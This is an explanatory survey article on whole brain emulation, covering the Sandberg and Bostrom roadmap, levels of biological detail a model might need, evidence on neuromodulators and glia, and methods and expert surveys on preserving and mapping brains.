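# Whole brain emulation and accelerated simulated minds

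## What is whole brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to map a particular brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, so that the model behaves as the brain did and through the same internal processes. It is usually called "uploading" in fiction and popular writing. Nobody has yet shown a validated emulation of any animal or human brain, but the idea is influential in philosophy and in speculation about the future, mostly because of two arguments.

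The argument that emulated minds could run faster than biological ones starts from the fact that a program's speed depends on the computer running it. If a computer could simulate a thousand seconds of brain activity every second, the emulated person would do a thousand years of thinking in one year.

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument, which concerns the number of simulated minds rather than their speed. If advanced civilisations commonly arise and run large numbers of simulated people like their own ancestors, then most minds with experiences like ours are simulated, and we should think we are probably among them.

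### Origins and size of the field

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) traces the idea to a 1929 book by the physicist J. D. Bernal and credits Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis, a 1989 report. Merkle thought that a full analysis of the wiring of something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". Nearly four decades later, the largest piece of human brain imaged at the resolution of single synapses is about a cubic millimetre.

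Organised work on whole brain emulation dates from a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held on 26 and 27 May 2007. The event notice, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), lists computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology among the invited fields. The participants deliberately left ethics, identity and theory of mind for another occasion. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote up the results the next year as a technical roadmap, and most of the field's vocabulary still comes from it.

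Its main successor is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a long survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even when neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included, but they admit that the number is hard to pin down. Its short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says everyone who focuses specifically on the subject would fit in one workshop room. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the survey's project lead expects a human emulation in the next few decades, but not the next few years. That is one informed person's judgement, and it rests on the recent fall in the cost of mapping brains, which is only part of the work of emulating one.

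### The working parts of a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. Neurons signal mainly by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second and travel down a long fibre to other cells. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the sending neuron usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses vary in strength, and activity changes their strength. Lasting change of this kind is called plasticity, and it underlies learning. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often over a wide area and for seconds or longer. The same wiring can therefore behave differently from one hour to the next, which suggests that a wiring diagram alone will not be enough to emulate a brain.

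### Emulation and simulation

The distinction between simulation and emulation is important in this field, though everyday usage treats the words as near synonyms. A simulation matches some of a brain's outputs or properties, whether or not it works the same way inside. An emulation reproduces the brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a version in equations. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the brain at time $t$, $I$ its inputs and $O$ its outputs. Then

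$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

Here $f$ is the update rule, which takes the brain from one moment to the next, and $g$ turns the brain's state into output. A model has its own state $X$ and its own rules:

$$X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), \qquad O(t) = G(X(t)).$$

The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if it also satisfies $F = f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition rules out a model that runs on different principles and gives the right outputs only because $G$ was cleverly chosen.

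Taken strictly, the definition is impossible to meet, because no model of a brain could track the original for long. Small differences in a chaotic system grow until two copies have nothing in common, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. But brains are also noisy, and people remain recognisably themselves despite the noise. They therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would do things the person might have done, but it would not predict exactly what the person will do.

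The form of $f$ depends on the chosen level of detail, because someone must first decide what belongs in the state. This decision is harder for a brain than for a computer. Programmers who emulate an old computer copy the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor. They can safely ignore the currents in its transistors because engineers designed the machine to allow it. Nobody designed the brain, and there is no list of the properties an emulation must include.

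Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory trace, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point about a recording of a whole life, which they estimate would contain under $2 \times 10^{14}$ bits, while the brain has at least $10^{14}$ synaptic strengths that could be almost anywhere in a table of $10^{22}$ possible connections.

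Not everyone keeps to this usage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a brain model on data that scientists will collect over five years. Training a model to fit data does not make it an emulation, however good the fit. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* concerns the company Eon Systems, which published code for a fly brain model but had not released the part that joins the model to a simulated body. (The code follows a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Shiu is also an author of the 2025 survey and holds equity in Eon, as the survey's website discloses.)

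The website *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include different cell types, represent each neuron at least as a simple spiking unit, and run on the timescale of spikes. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, and how faithful it is remains a separate question. The standard doesn't require plasticity or neuromodulators, so a model could meet it and still be unable to learn anything.

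### From living brain to running model

Researchers first record neurons in living brains, using either electrodes or microscopes with dyes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. Recording alone gives only correlations, so to find causes, they can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the others respond.

The next steps destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically to preserve its structure, remove it, and cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick. They then image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, and marks the synapses. People correct the software's mistakes in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

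A connectome lacks most of the numbers a model needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. Modellers have to infer these from the recordings, from the shapes in the images, or from molecular labels where they exist. A computer can then run the model by applying the update rule over and over. The last step, embodiment, connects the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its output changes its sensory input. If the model's behaviour or activity is wrong, the error should be traceable to something an earlier step missed.

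The 2008 roadmap had a shorter pipeline of scanning, translation into software, and simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that a good enough scan would reveal function as well as structure, and they listed this as one of their main uncertainties. Zanichelli and colleagues consider recording living brains as important as mapping them, because structure alone leaves too many of the model's parameters undetermined. They expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so they plan to learn how structure predicts function in worms, flies and young fish, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. Under that plan, a human emulation would rely heavily on rules that researchers had worked out in other species.

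### Degrees of success

Sandberg and Bostrom rank what a project might achieve, from an inventory of parts up to the survival of a person.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with each scanned object matched to an object in the model |
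| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the original person |
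| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The emulation is a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are milestones and not yet emulations. The roadmap deals mainly with levels 1 to 5 and says it is not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve 6a, 6b or 6c.

They do not say which levels the two famous arguments need, but the arguments' claims make it fairly clear. Much of the speed-up argument is about doing a thousand years of research in one year. Level 6a is enough for that, together with the capacity to learn from level 4, since a researcher who couldn't form new memories would make little progress. Level 5 matters only if the work requires a particular person's skills. If the claim is that somebody lives through those thousand years, the argument needs level 6b as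 well, and anyone who hopes to be that person needs 6c.

The simulation argument requires level 6b. We have experiences, so we could be simulated only if simulated people can have experiences. The argument does not require levels 5 or 6c, because the simulated people need not be copies of anyone.

The two arguments therefore require different philosophical commitments. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that everything up to 6a can go ahead without strong metaphysical assumptions, but that 6b is possible only if the same mental state can arise in different physical materials. Someone who doubts that a computer could be conscious can still accept the speed-up argument as a claim about work, but has to reject the simulation argument.

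### What has to be true

Sandberg and Bostrom follow the writer Nick Szabo, who held that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions along with experiments that bear on them. They list six assumptions about computation and neuroscience. They state outright what would make the project fail for only one of these, scale separation, so readers have to infer a test for most of the others from the wording of the assumption.

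Computability is the assumption that a computer can in principle calculate what the brain does, or at least that any part it cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour. The authors expect that if this assumption is false, even carefully built models will differ greatly from real brains. Such differences would be weak evidence at first, because missing data also causes them. A convincing refutation would identify a physical process in neurons that no computer can calculate and show that it alters behaviour.

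Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that nobody has to understand the brain as a whole to emulate it, an assumption they call non-organicism. Given the parts and the local rules by which they interact, the larger patterns should emerge. For example, a correct model would produce brain-wide rhythms even if its builders didn't know what the rhythms were for. The assumption would be false if a complete and accurate set of parts and rules reliably failed to produce such patterns. A milder failure seems more likely, in which modellers cannot tell which data to collect without a theory of what a circuit does. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding of this kind is necessary.

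Component tractability means that scientists can understand the brain's parts well enough to model them accurately. A counterexample would be a type of synapse or neuron whose responses no model could predict as accurately as noise allows, even after experimenters had measured everything they could about it.

Brain-centredness is the assumption that a model needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of the body. The assumption would be false if the model behaved correctly only after modellers had added every organ in detail. If it failed only partially, the extra work would vary greatly depending on which part was missing. The spinal cord, for instance, can learn, but it has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so including it would add very little work.

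Simulation tractability is the assumption that someone can build a computer able to run the model. A proof that no practical machine could run an adequate model would refute it. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that simulating quantum interactions throughout a brain may never be feasible, so whether the assumption holds depends heavily on how much detail an adequate model must contain.

Whole brain emulation depends on scale separation, the assumption that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, simple rules can replace all the smaller-scale detail without changing what happens at larger scales. Scale separation holds in lasers, where physicists can predict the growth and decay of the light without following each atom, but not in turbulent fluids. If it failed at every level of the brain, the authors accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible. If it failed at only one level,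 modellers could work at a finer one, but they would have more to scan, measure and compute.

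## How much biological detail would a faithful emulation need?

The answer depends on scale separation, which decides what a brain model can leave out. Let $x(t)$ be the complete state of a brain, down to its molecules. Let $h$ be a rule that compresses this state into a coarser description, such as a list of which neurons are firing and how strong each synapse is:

$$z(t) = h(x(t)).$$

Scale separation holds at the coarser level if some rule $F$ predicts the next description from the current one and the inputs $I$ alone:

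$$z(t+1) \approx F(I, z(t)).$$

In other words, two brains that match on every item in the list will go on to behave alike, whatever their molecules are doing.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite computer chips and lasers as systems that meet this condition. In a chip, many slightly different currents count as the same bit, so anyone who knows the bits can work out the next ones. Turbulent fluid fails the condition because its eddies come in all sizes and affect one another, which leaves a modeller no natural place to stop adding detail. Engineers can still estimate averages, such as the drag on a wing, but they cannot predict where a particular eddy will be in a minute.

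If brains were like turbulent fluid at every level, any model would omit lower-level details that affect higher-level behavior. These omissions would make the model diverge from the brain, so it could not be an emulation. It might still be a useful simulation of brains in general, much as a drag estimate is useful for turbulent fluid.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels of detail at which an emulation might stop. It might use a simple rule for signal strength at each synapse instead of simulating the underlying chemistry. At a finer level, it might track the concentration of a substance instead of its individual molecules. They think it less likely that an emulation could replace whole minicolumns, which are small groups of neurons in the cortex, with single units.

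### The ladder of levels

John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 Oxford workshop, proposed ranking models by how much detail they contain. The roadmap uses an adapted version of his ranking.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, at a high level |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as one module, wired as is typical of the species |
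| 3 | Analogue network population model | Activity of neurons or groups of neurons, averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
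| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins join together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where the complexes sit and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models near the top of the table need little computing power, but building them requires knowing what each brain area computes. Models near the bottom rely on well-understood physics instead, but they need enormous amounts of data and computing power. At level 11, quantum physics may limit what a scanner could record.

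There are good reasons to doubt that levels 1 to 3 are enough. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. A model that averages over groups of neurons would miss this. Averaging over time is also risky. People recognise images faster than a neuron's average firing rate could convey the information, and some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order of spikes less than 5 milliseconds apart. Sandberg and Bostrom say there is incomplete evidence that exact spike timing is essential, but they keep the timing to be safe.

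It is harder to say whether level 4 is enough. Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model has only two variables but, by his own count, reproduces 21 features of real firing. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents ion channels explicitly, reproduces 19 and needs about a hundred times as much computing. So a simple rule can sometimes replace the ion channels, at least for the firing patterns of a single cell. But a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, can combine signals in ways that make one cell act like a small network. A model that treats the neuron as a single point would lose this, whereas a level 5 model with several compartments could keep it.

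Sandberg and Bostrom also informally polled the workshop on how much detail an emulation would need. Most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, though mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably needed to capture everything neurons compute.

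The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap lists only thirteen participants, all of whom had come to a workshop on how to build emulations, and it doesn't give the wording of the question or a full tally. No participant had a working emulation to check their answer against, so the poll shows only what informed people would have tried first in 2007. It still shaped the roadmap, which concentrates on levels 4 to 6. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it an unresolved and entirely empirical question which details are necessary.

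### Chemical signals outside the wiring

The roadmap also lists complications that a basic model of neurons and synapses might miss. Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimated how likely an emulation is to need each one and how hard it would be to include.

| Complication | Likelihood of being needed (2008) | Difficulty if needed (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Short-term synaptic change | Very likely | Minor |
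| Unknown neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
| Unknown ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Diffusion of chemicals between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| The body's chemical environment | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and remodelling | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Electrical field effects | Possible | Medium |
| Activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound |
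| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analogue computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

Short-term synaptic change is the easiest to add. When a neuron fires repeatedly, its synapses become more or less likely to release neurotransmitter. The change lasts tens of milliseconds or more, which is longer than a spike but shorter than the changes behind learning. It probably helps the brain filter signals by their timing, for example in hearing and movement control. Modellers usually need only one to three extra numbers per synapse to represent it, and many models already include them.

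Neuromodulators are a bigger problem than the table suggests. In 2008 biologists knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find around 50 more transmitters within 20 years. They rated the difficulty as minor because an unknown substance should be similar to the known ones. But elsewhere in the roadmap they call it "a sizeable challenge" to model all these interactions quantitatively, and that description has proved more accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that most models still leave out neuromodulation, and that researchers' fluorescent sensors detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of known neuromodulators. Finding out what dopamine does to each type of neuron takes a great many experiments, even though adding a variable for it to a model takes very little computing.

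Many of these substances also spread through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that have no synapse with the sender. Nitric oxide (which the roadmap mistakenly calls nitrous oxide) can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. Dopamine from a single synapse may be detectable 20 micrometres away, with a half-life of about 100 milliseconds. A model that includes this spread needs the geometry of the spaces between cells and a way to calculate diffusion. Sandberg and Bostrom considered such signals only somewhat likely to be necessary.

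In worms, at least, that now looks too low. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well wiring predicts signalling in a nematode whose wiring diagram biologists first published in 1986. They engineered worms with neurons that respond to purple light and glow when active. In each immobilized worm, they activated one neuron at a time with a laser and recorded the other neurons in the head. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the pairs they tested, about 6%, activating one neuron reliably produced a response in the other.

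They then built a model from the wiring diagram and activated the same neurons in it. The wiring was somewhat informative, since pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But over all pairs, the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time ($R^2$ was below zero). In many directly connected pairs, activating one neuron reliably produced no response in the other. When the researchers fitted the strength and sign of every connection in the diagram to the data, the predictions improved but were still poor, so under the model's assumptions, missing parameters could not fully explain the errors.

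To look for signals outside the wiring, they repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) and certain other neuromodulators. The mutants had proportionally fewer working connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better. For example, in normal worms a neuron called RID activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection, and in the mutants these responses shrank or disappeared. In all, 53 pairs of neurons had working connections in normal worms but reliably lacked them in mutants. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as the rest, although neuropeptides are better known for slowly changing how excitable neurons are.

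The atlas does not show that neuropeptides account for most of the mismatch. The fit was still poor in the mutants, and wrong assumptions in the model about timing or nonlinearity could explain part of the mismatch. The engineered worms also crawled at only about a seventh of the normal speed. Diffusion suits a very small animal, but Randi and colleagues point out that a larger brain might limit how fast, how strongly or how far neuropeptides act. Still, mammals have the same kind of molecular machinery, so a human emulation could safely leave these signals out only if someone showed that they make little difference.

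### Gap junctions

The likelihood table has no row for gap junctions, which are pores that let current flow directly between two neurons. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom describe them as relatively rare in mammals but present in at least the retina and two regions of the brainstem. Gap junctions act almost instantly, and they take a lot of computation to simulate because the neurons they join affect each other's voltage all the time, so the computer has to update those neurons together. If neurons share only chemical synapses, the simulation can pass a message between them whenever one spikes.

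In the worm atlas, the left and right neurons of a matching pair were eight times as likely to influence each other as two neurons chosen at random. Gap junctions often join such pairs, but the paired neurons also have similar wiring and gene activity, so the junctions may not fully explain the difference. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions among the features whose importance is still poorly understood.

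### Glia

By 2008 there was evidence that glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and that waves of calcium spread through networks of glia. Neuroscientists had long thought that glia only fed and insulated neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that an emulation might need to include glia, and that this would be a minor difficulty. If glia process information in fine detail, a model would need at least ten times as much storage. The amount of computation would increase less, because calcium levels in glia change over seconds rather than milliseconds.

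Later experiments have made a much stronger case for glia. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) studied how young zebrafish give up. They held each fish in gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it, which made it try to swim along with them. Sometimes the stripes responded to its swimming as if it were really moving. When they did not respond, the fish struggled harder for a while, then stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

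Neurons that release norepinephrine, a neuromodulator involved in alertness, drive both struggling and giving up, but by different routes. The researchers gave 14 fish a drug that prevents norepinephrine from raising calcium in astroglia, a type of glial cell. These fish gave up less than the 16 untreated fish did, but they struggled just as hard. Another drug, which blocks a different norepinephrine receptor, weakened the struggling in a group of 15 fish.

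Chen and colleagues traced the route through the glia. Norepinephrine raises calcium in the astroglia, which release ATP. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP to adenosine, and the adenosine activates neurons in the hindbrain that suppress swimming. When the researchers stimulated the astroglia while a drug silenced the neurons, ATP still rose, so the rise did not depend on neurons firing. In fish whose astroglia had an extra pump to remove calcium, less ATP appeared and the passive periods were shorter. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also reduced the time fish spent passive. Some of the imaging experiments used only four to seven fish per group, but the different methods gave consistent results.

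The same norepinephrine neurons that are involved in giving up also affect how the fish's brain responds to low oxygen. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that destroying these neurons with a laser almost eliminated the effects of low oxygen on fast activity across the brain.

Mice have a similar pathway. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied slices of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, where norepinephrine normally weakens synapses. When they used light to make nerve fibres release norepinephrine, the weakening began within 20 seconds and ended within two minutes of turning the light off. Deleting the relevant receptor from neurons made no difference, but deleting it from astrocytes, the mammalian counterparts of the fish's astroglia, prevented the weakening.

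Neither deletion was complete: the intact gene fell by 46% in the targeted neurons and by 37% in the targeted astrocytes. But the astrocyte deletion was still enough to abolish the effect, so incomplete deletion is unlikely to explain why nothing changed in the neuron experiment. The larger limitation is that the experiment tested only one kind of synapse, in slices of tissue, so it doesn't show what the pathway does in a living mouse. Astrocytes may also have other roles. According to the review *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, they respond to norepinephrine through another receptor by releasing lactate, which supports neurons while memories form.

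Together these findings make it "likely" rather than "possible" that an emulation needs glia, at least if it is supposed to respond to norepinephrine as a brain does. They also cast doubt on the "minor" difficulty rating, because the pathway depends on chemicals diffusing between cells, which the same table lists as medium difficulty.

A model may not need to include every molecule in the pathway that makes a fish give up swimming. A modeller could replace the whole chain with one slow variable that rises when the norepinephrine neurons fire and then suppresses swimming. If that worked under all the conditions that matter, it would be a good example of scale separation. But the model fish would not respond to caffeine, because it would contain no adenosine. Adenosine also helps to regulate sleep, so the modeller would need a second shortcut for sleep, and the two would have to interact correctly.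 At some point it may be easier to model the adenosine.

### Electrical fields and slow growth

When a neuron fires, its current also flows through the surrounding tissue and can make neighbouring neurons slightly more or less excitable, on roughly the timescale of the spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom rated these field effects as possibly necessary and of medium difficulty. Fluid and insulating myelin limit the effects in most parts of the brain, so they probably matter only locally, if at all, for instance in the olfactory system. To model them everywhere, a simulation would have to divide the brain into about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ cubes, each 10 micrometres across. This would take around 10 terabytes of memory and about as much processing as a detailed compartment model of every neuron and glial cell.

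Remodelling is much slower. Dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, can change within hours or days, though most last for months. Dendrites grow and retract over months. A few regions of the adult brain also produce new neurons, which takes more than a week. The 2008 table lists all this as somewhat likely to be needed and of medium difficulty. Simulating it would take little computation compared with simulating neural activity, but a model would need rules for how cells grow and press against each other. An emulation that ran for only a few days could probably leave out new neurons, but the very long runs assumed in the speed-up argument would have to include them.

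### The quantum and analogue objections

Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, among others, have proposed that the brain relies on quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry. One version of the proposal places these effects in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain's neurons contain about $10^{16}$ microtubules. If each stored one quantum bit and all of them formed one system, an ordinary computer emulating the brain would have to track about $2^{10^{16}}$ numbers, which no physical machine could do. If quantum effects stayed within single cells, an emulation would still need about $10^{11}$ linked quantum computers with 130,000 quantum bits each.

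The main argument against quantum computation in the brain is that the quantum states would not last long enough. Such states must stay isolated from their surroundings to be useful for computing, and the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that in the brain they would break down within $10^{-13}$ seconds at most, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neural activity. Supporters reply that some mechanism may protect the states for longer. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that quantum effects play an important role in intelligence or consciousness. They add that if every cell had such enormous computing power, a large brain that uses a lot of energy would seem unnecessary. They rated it very unlikely that an emulation would need quantum computation.

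The analogue objection is more common and easier to answer. Voltages in the brain vary continuously, whereas a digital computer stores each number with limited precision. But a computer can make its rounding errors as small as necessary by using more bits. With $M$ bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error is roughly

$$20\log_{10}(2^M) \approx 6M \text{ decibels}.$$

Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly fluctuate by around a millivolt, with background noise in the tens of microvolts. The signal is therefore at most about 100 times the noise, or 40 decibels, and seven bits are enough to keep the rounding error below the noise. A real simulation would use more bits because small errors can build up over many steps, but ordinary computers use 32 or 64 bits.

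The objection could succeed only if the brain used continuous quantities with unlimited precision, which might in theory let it calculate things no digital computer can. This is very unlikely, because brains are noisy and made of atoms.

### Molecules and noise

A better argument for modelling individual molecules requires no exotic physics. A dendritic spine is so small that it may contain only a few copies of an important molecule. A chance collision can therefore determine whether a chain of reactions starts, and chance can similarly determine whether a gene switches on. A model that uses average concentrations leaves these events out. They also matter for learning, because about 200 chemical species take part in changing synapses and long-lasting changes require gene activity. Many proteins can exist in several modified forms, and in the worst case there would be so many combinations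 that a model would have to track molecules one by one. Experiments have also found that a single neuron can influence a decision, so there is a possible path from one molecule to a person's behaviour. Each step has some support, though from separate experiments.

The reply is that brains already work despite this randomness. If chance decides whether a synapse strengthens, the same brain in the same situation could have produced either outcome. A model therefore needs only to produce each outcome with the right probability, without tracking every molecule. An ordinary random number generator can do that unless the apparent noise contains some hidden order. The chemistry may also be simpler than it looks, with much of the network of 200 molecular species serving as backups for a few basic functions, such as starting and maintaining a synaptic change.

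This reply justifies ignoring differences smaller than the noise, but not ignoring a whole substance or process. The neuropeptides in the worm and the adenosine in the fish tend to push activity in a particular direction, so leaving them out causes an error that doesn't average away. A model that relies on chance also needs the right probabilities, which may depend on which proteins each synapse contains. If so, modellers could leave the molecules out of the simulation but would still have to measure or infer them from the brain. Rough values may not be enough, because although different combinations of ion channels can give a neuron the same activity, the combinations that work lie in narrow, isolated regions of parameter space.

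The recent evidence therefore favours models nearer to level 6 than level 4 that also represent glia and diffusing chemicals. It gives no comparable reason to include the detail of levels 8 to 11. Zanichelli and colleagues want to settle the matter by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, flies and young fish. Modellers could then remove one component at a time and see what changes. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that the first emulations might need more detail than later ones, because nobody can tell which details are unnecessary until a detailed model works.

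## Can a whole human brain be preserved and mapped?

Mapping a human brain would take years, but brain tissue starts to break down as soon as its blood supply stops, so technicians would have to preserve the brain before imaging it. They would need to keep the wiring intact and retain as many as possible of the molecules that an emulation may need.

### Fixation and cold storage

Laboratories usually preserve brain tissue for microscopy by fixing it with aldehydes such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde. These small molecules link neighbouring proteins into a mesh. The cells die, but their membranes, synapses and most of their proteins stay in place. The fastest way to fix a large brain is perfusion, in which a technician pumps the fixative through the brain's blood vessels. Soaking the brain is simpler, but the fixative has to diffuse inwards from the surface, and the deepest regions may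 decay before it arrives.

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines fixation with cold storage. After fixing the brain by perfusion, the technician pumps in a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, and raises its concentration over several hours. Some protocols add a detergent to help the cryoprotectant pass from the blood vessels into the tissue. Once it has replaced enough of the water, the technician cools the brain to about −135 °C. The liquid in the tissue sets like glass instead of forming ice crystals, which would tear the cells, and chemical change practically stops. Decades later, someone could warm the brain, wash out the cryoprotectant and slice it.

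Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy, who developed the method, tested it on rabbit and pig brains in 2015. After rewarming the brains, they could still trace the branches of neurons and see synapses clearly under an electron microscope. No existing technique can revive such a brain, because the aldehydes have bound its proteins together. Cryopreservation without aldehydes might one day be reversible, but *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have reversed it only in small organisms such as nematodes, and not yet in any mammal.

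There is less evidence for human brains. All the brain maps described below came from fixed tissue, so fixation can preserve wiring well enough to trace. But most of that tissue came from laboratory animals under controlled conditions, and the largest human sample came from a living patient during surgery. Preserving the brain of someone who dies of an illness is harder. Everywhere that McKenzie and colleagues know of, the law requires technicians to wait for legal death, so even a team at the bedside starts after the heart has stopped. Without such a team, the delay may be hours or days. The blood vessels also become harder to perfuse during the delay, and many researchers think this happens before the cells themselves break down.

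### Losing the brain's activity

Fixation stops all activity in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to erase working memory, which may exist only as a pattern of firing. A scan may also miss calcium concentrations, neuromodulators that were still diffusing, and how much neurotransmitter each synapse had left to release. They predict the emulated person would have amnesia for the period just before preservation.

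They argue that older memories would survive, because people can recover after their brain activity has stopped. Their examples are patients who wake from comas and people who nearly drown in cold water, whose brains can become so cold that activity temporarily ceases. If long-term memories existed only as ongoing activity, the people rescued from cold water would wake up without them. (Comas are weaker evidence, because a comatose brain is usually still active.)

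This is a good reason to think that long-term memories have a stable physical form, but it does not show that fixation preserves that form. Someone who recovers from near-drowning still has living cells, with their proteins and ion channels in place. An emulation has only what the fixative preserved and the microscope recorded, so modellers have to supply everything else. Typical values are probably good enough for calcium levels, which change quickly in a living brain anyway, but not for whatever makes one synapse stronger than another.

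### What practitioners expect

McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people, and 22 responded between April and June 2025. Seventeen of 21 agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details, though only six agreed strongly. Seventeen respondents said that if they could trace the wiring in enough samples of a brain, they would be more than 95% confident that most of its long-term memories had survived. Four said that no such measurement could convince them.

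Respondents then considered what might go wrong if they, or someone they knew, died within the next month. On average, they gave a 38% chance that current methods would fail to preserve the necessary information even under ideal conditions, a 36% chance that preservation would fail because the person died too far from a provider, and a 35% chance that it would fail because of poor execution. A few extreme answers can shift these means considerably in such a small group. Each estimate also assumes that everything else goes well, and the risks are correlated, so multiplying the chances of avoiding each failure would not give an overall chance of success.

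McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in this field are probably more optimistic than other scientists, and several of them work for preservation organisations. So 38% is, if anything, likely to be too low.

Respondents disagreed widely about how soon after death a brain must be preserved. They estimated when it would become impossible to trace 95% of synapses to their cells, assuming that cooling began within minutes of the heart stopping. Most thought the chance of this would reach 50% between three hours and five days after death, with the steepest rise between 12 and 24 hours.

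It is also unclear how many synapses a brain can lose before its memories disappear. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment that removed whole dendritic branches, with thousands of synapses, from neurons in the visual cortex. The neurons still responded to lines at much the same angles. This suggests that brains have some redundancy, but a particular memory may be more fragile than a neuron's preference for lines at a certain angle.

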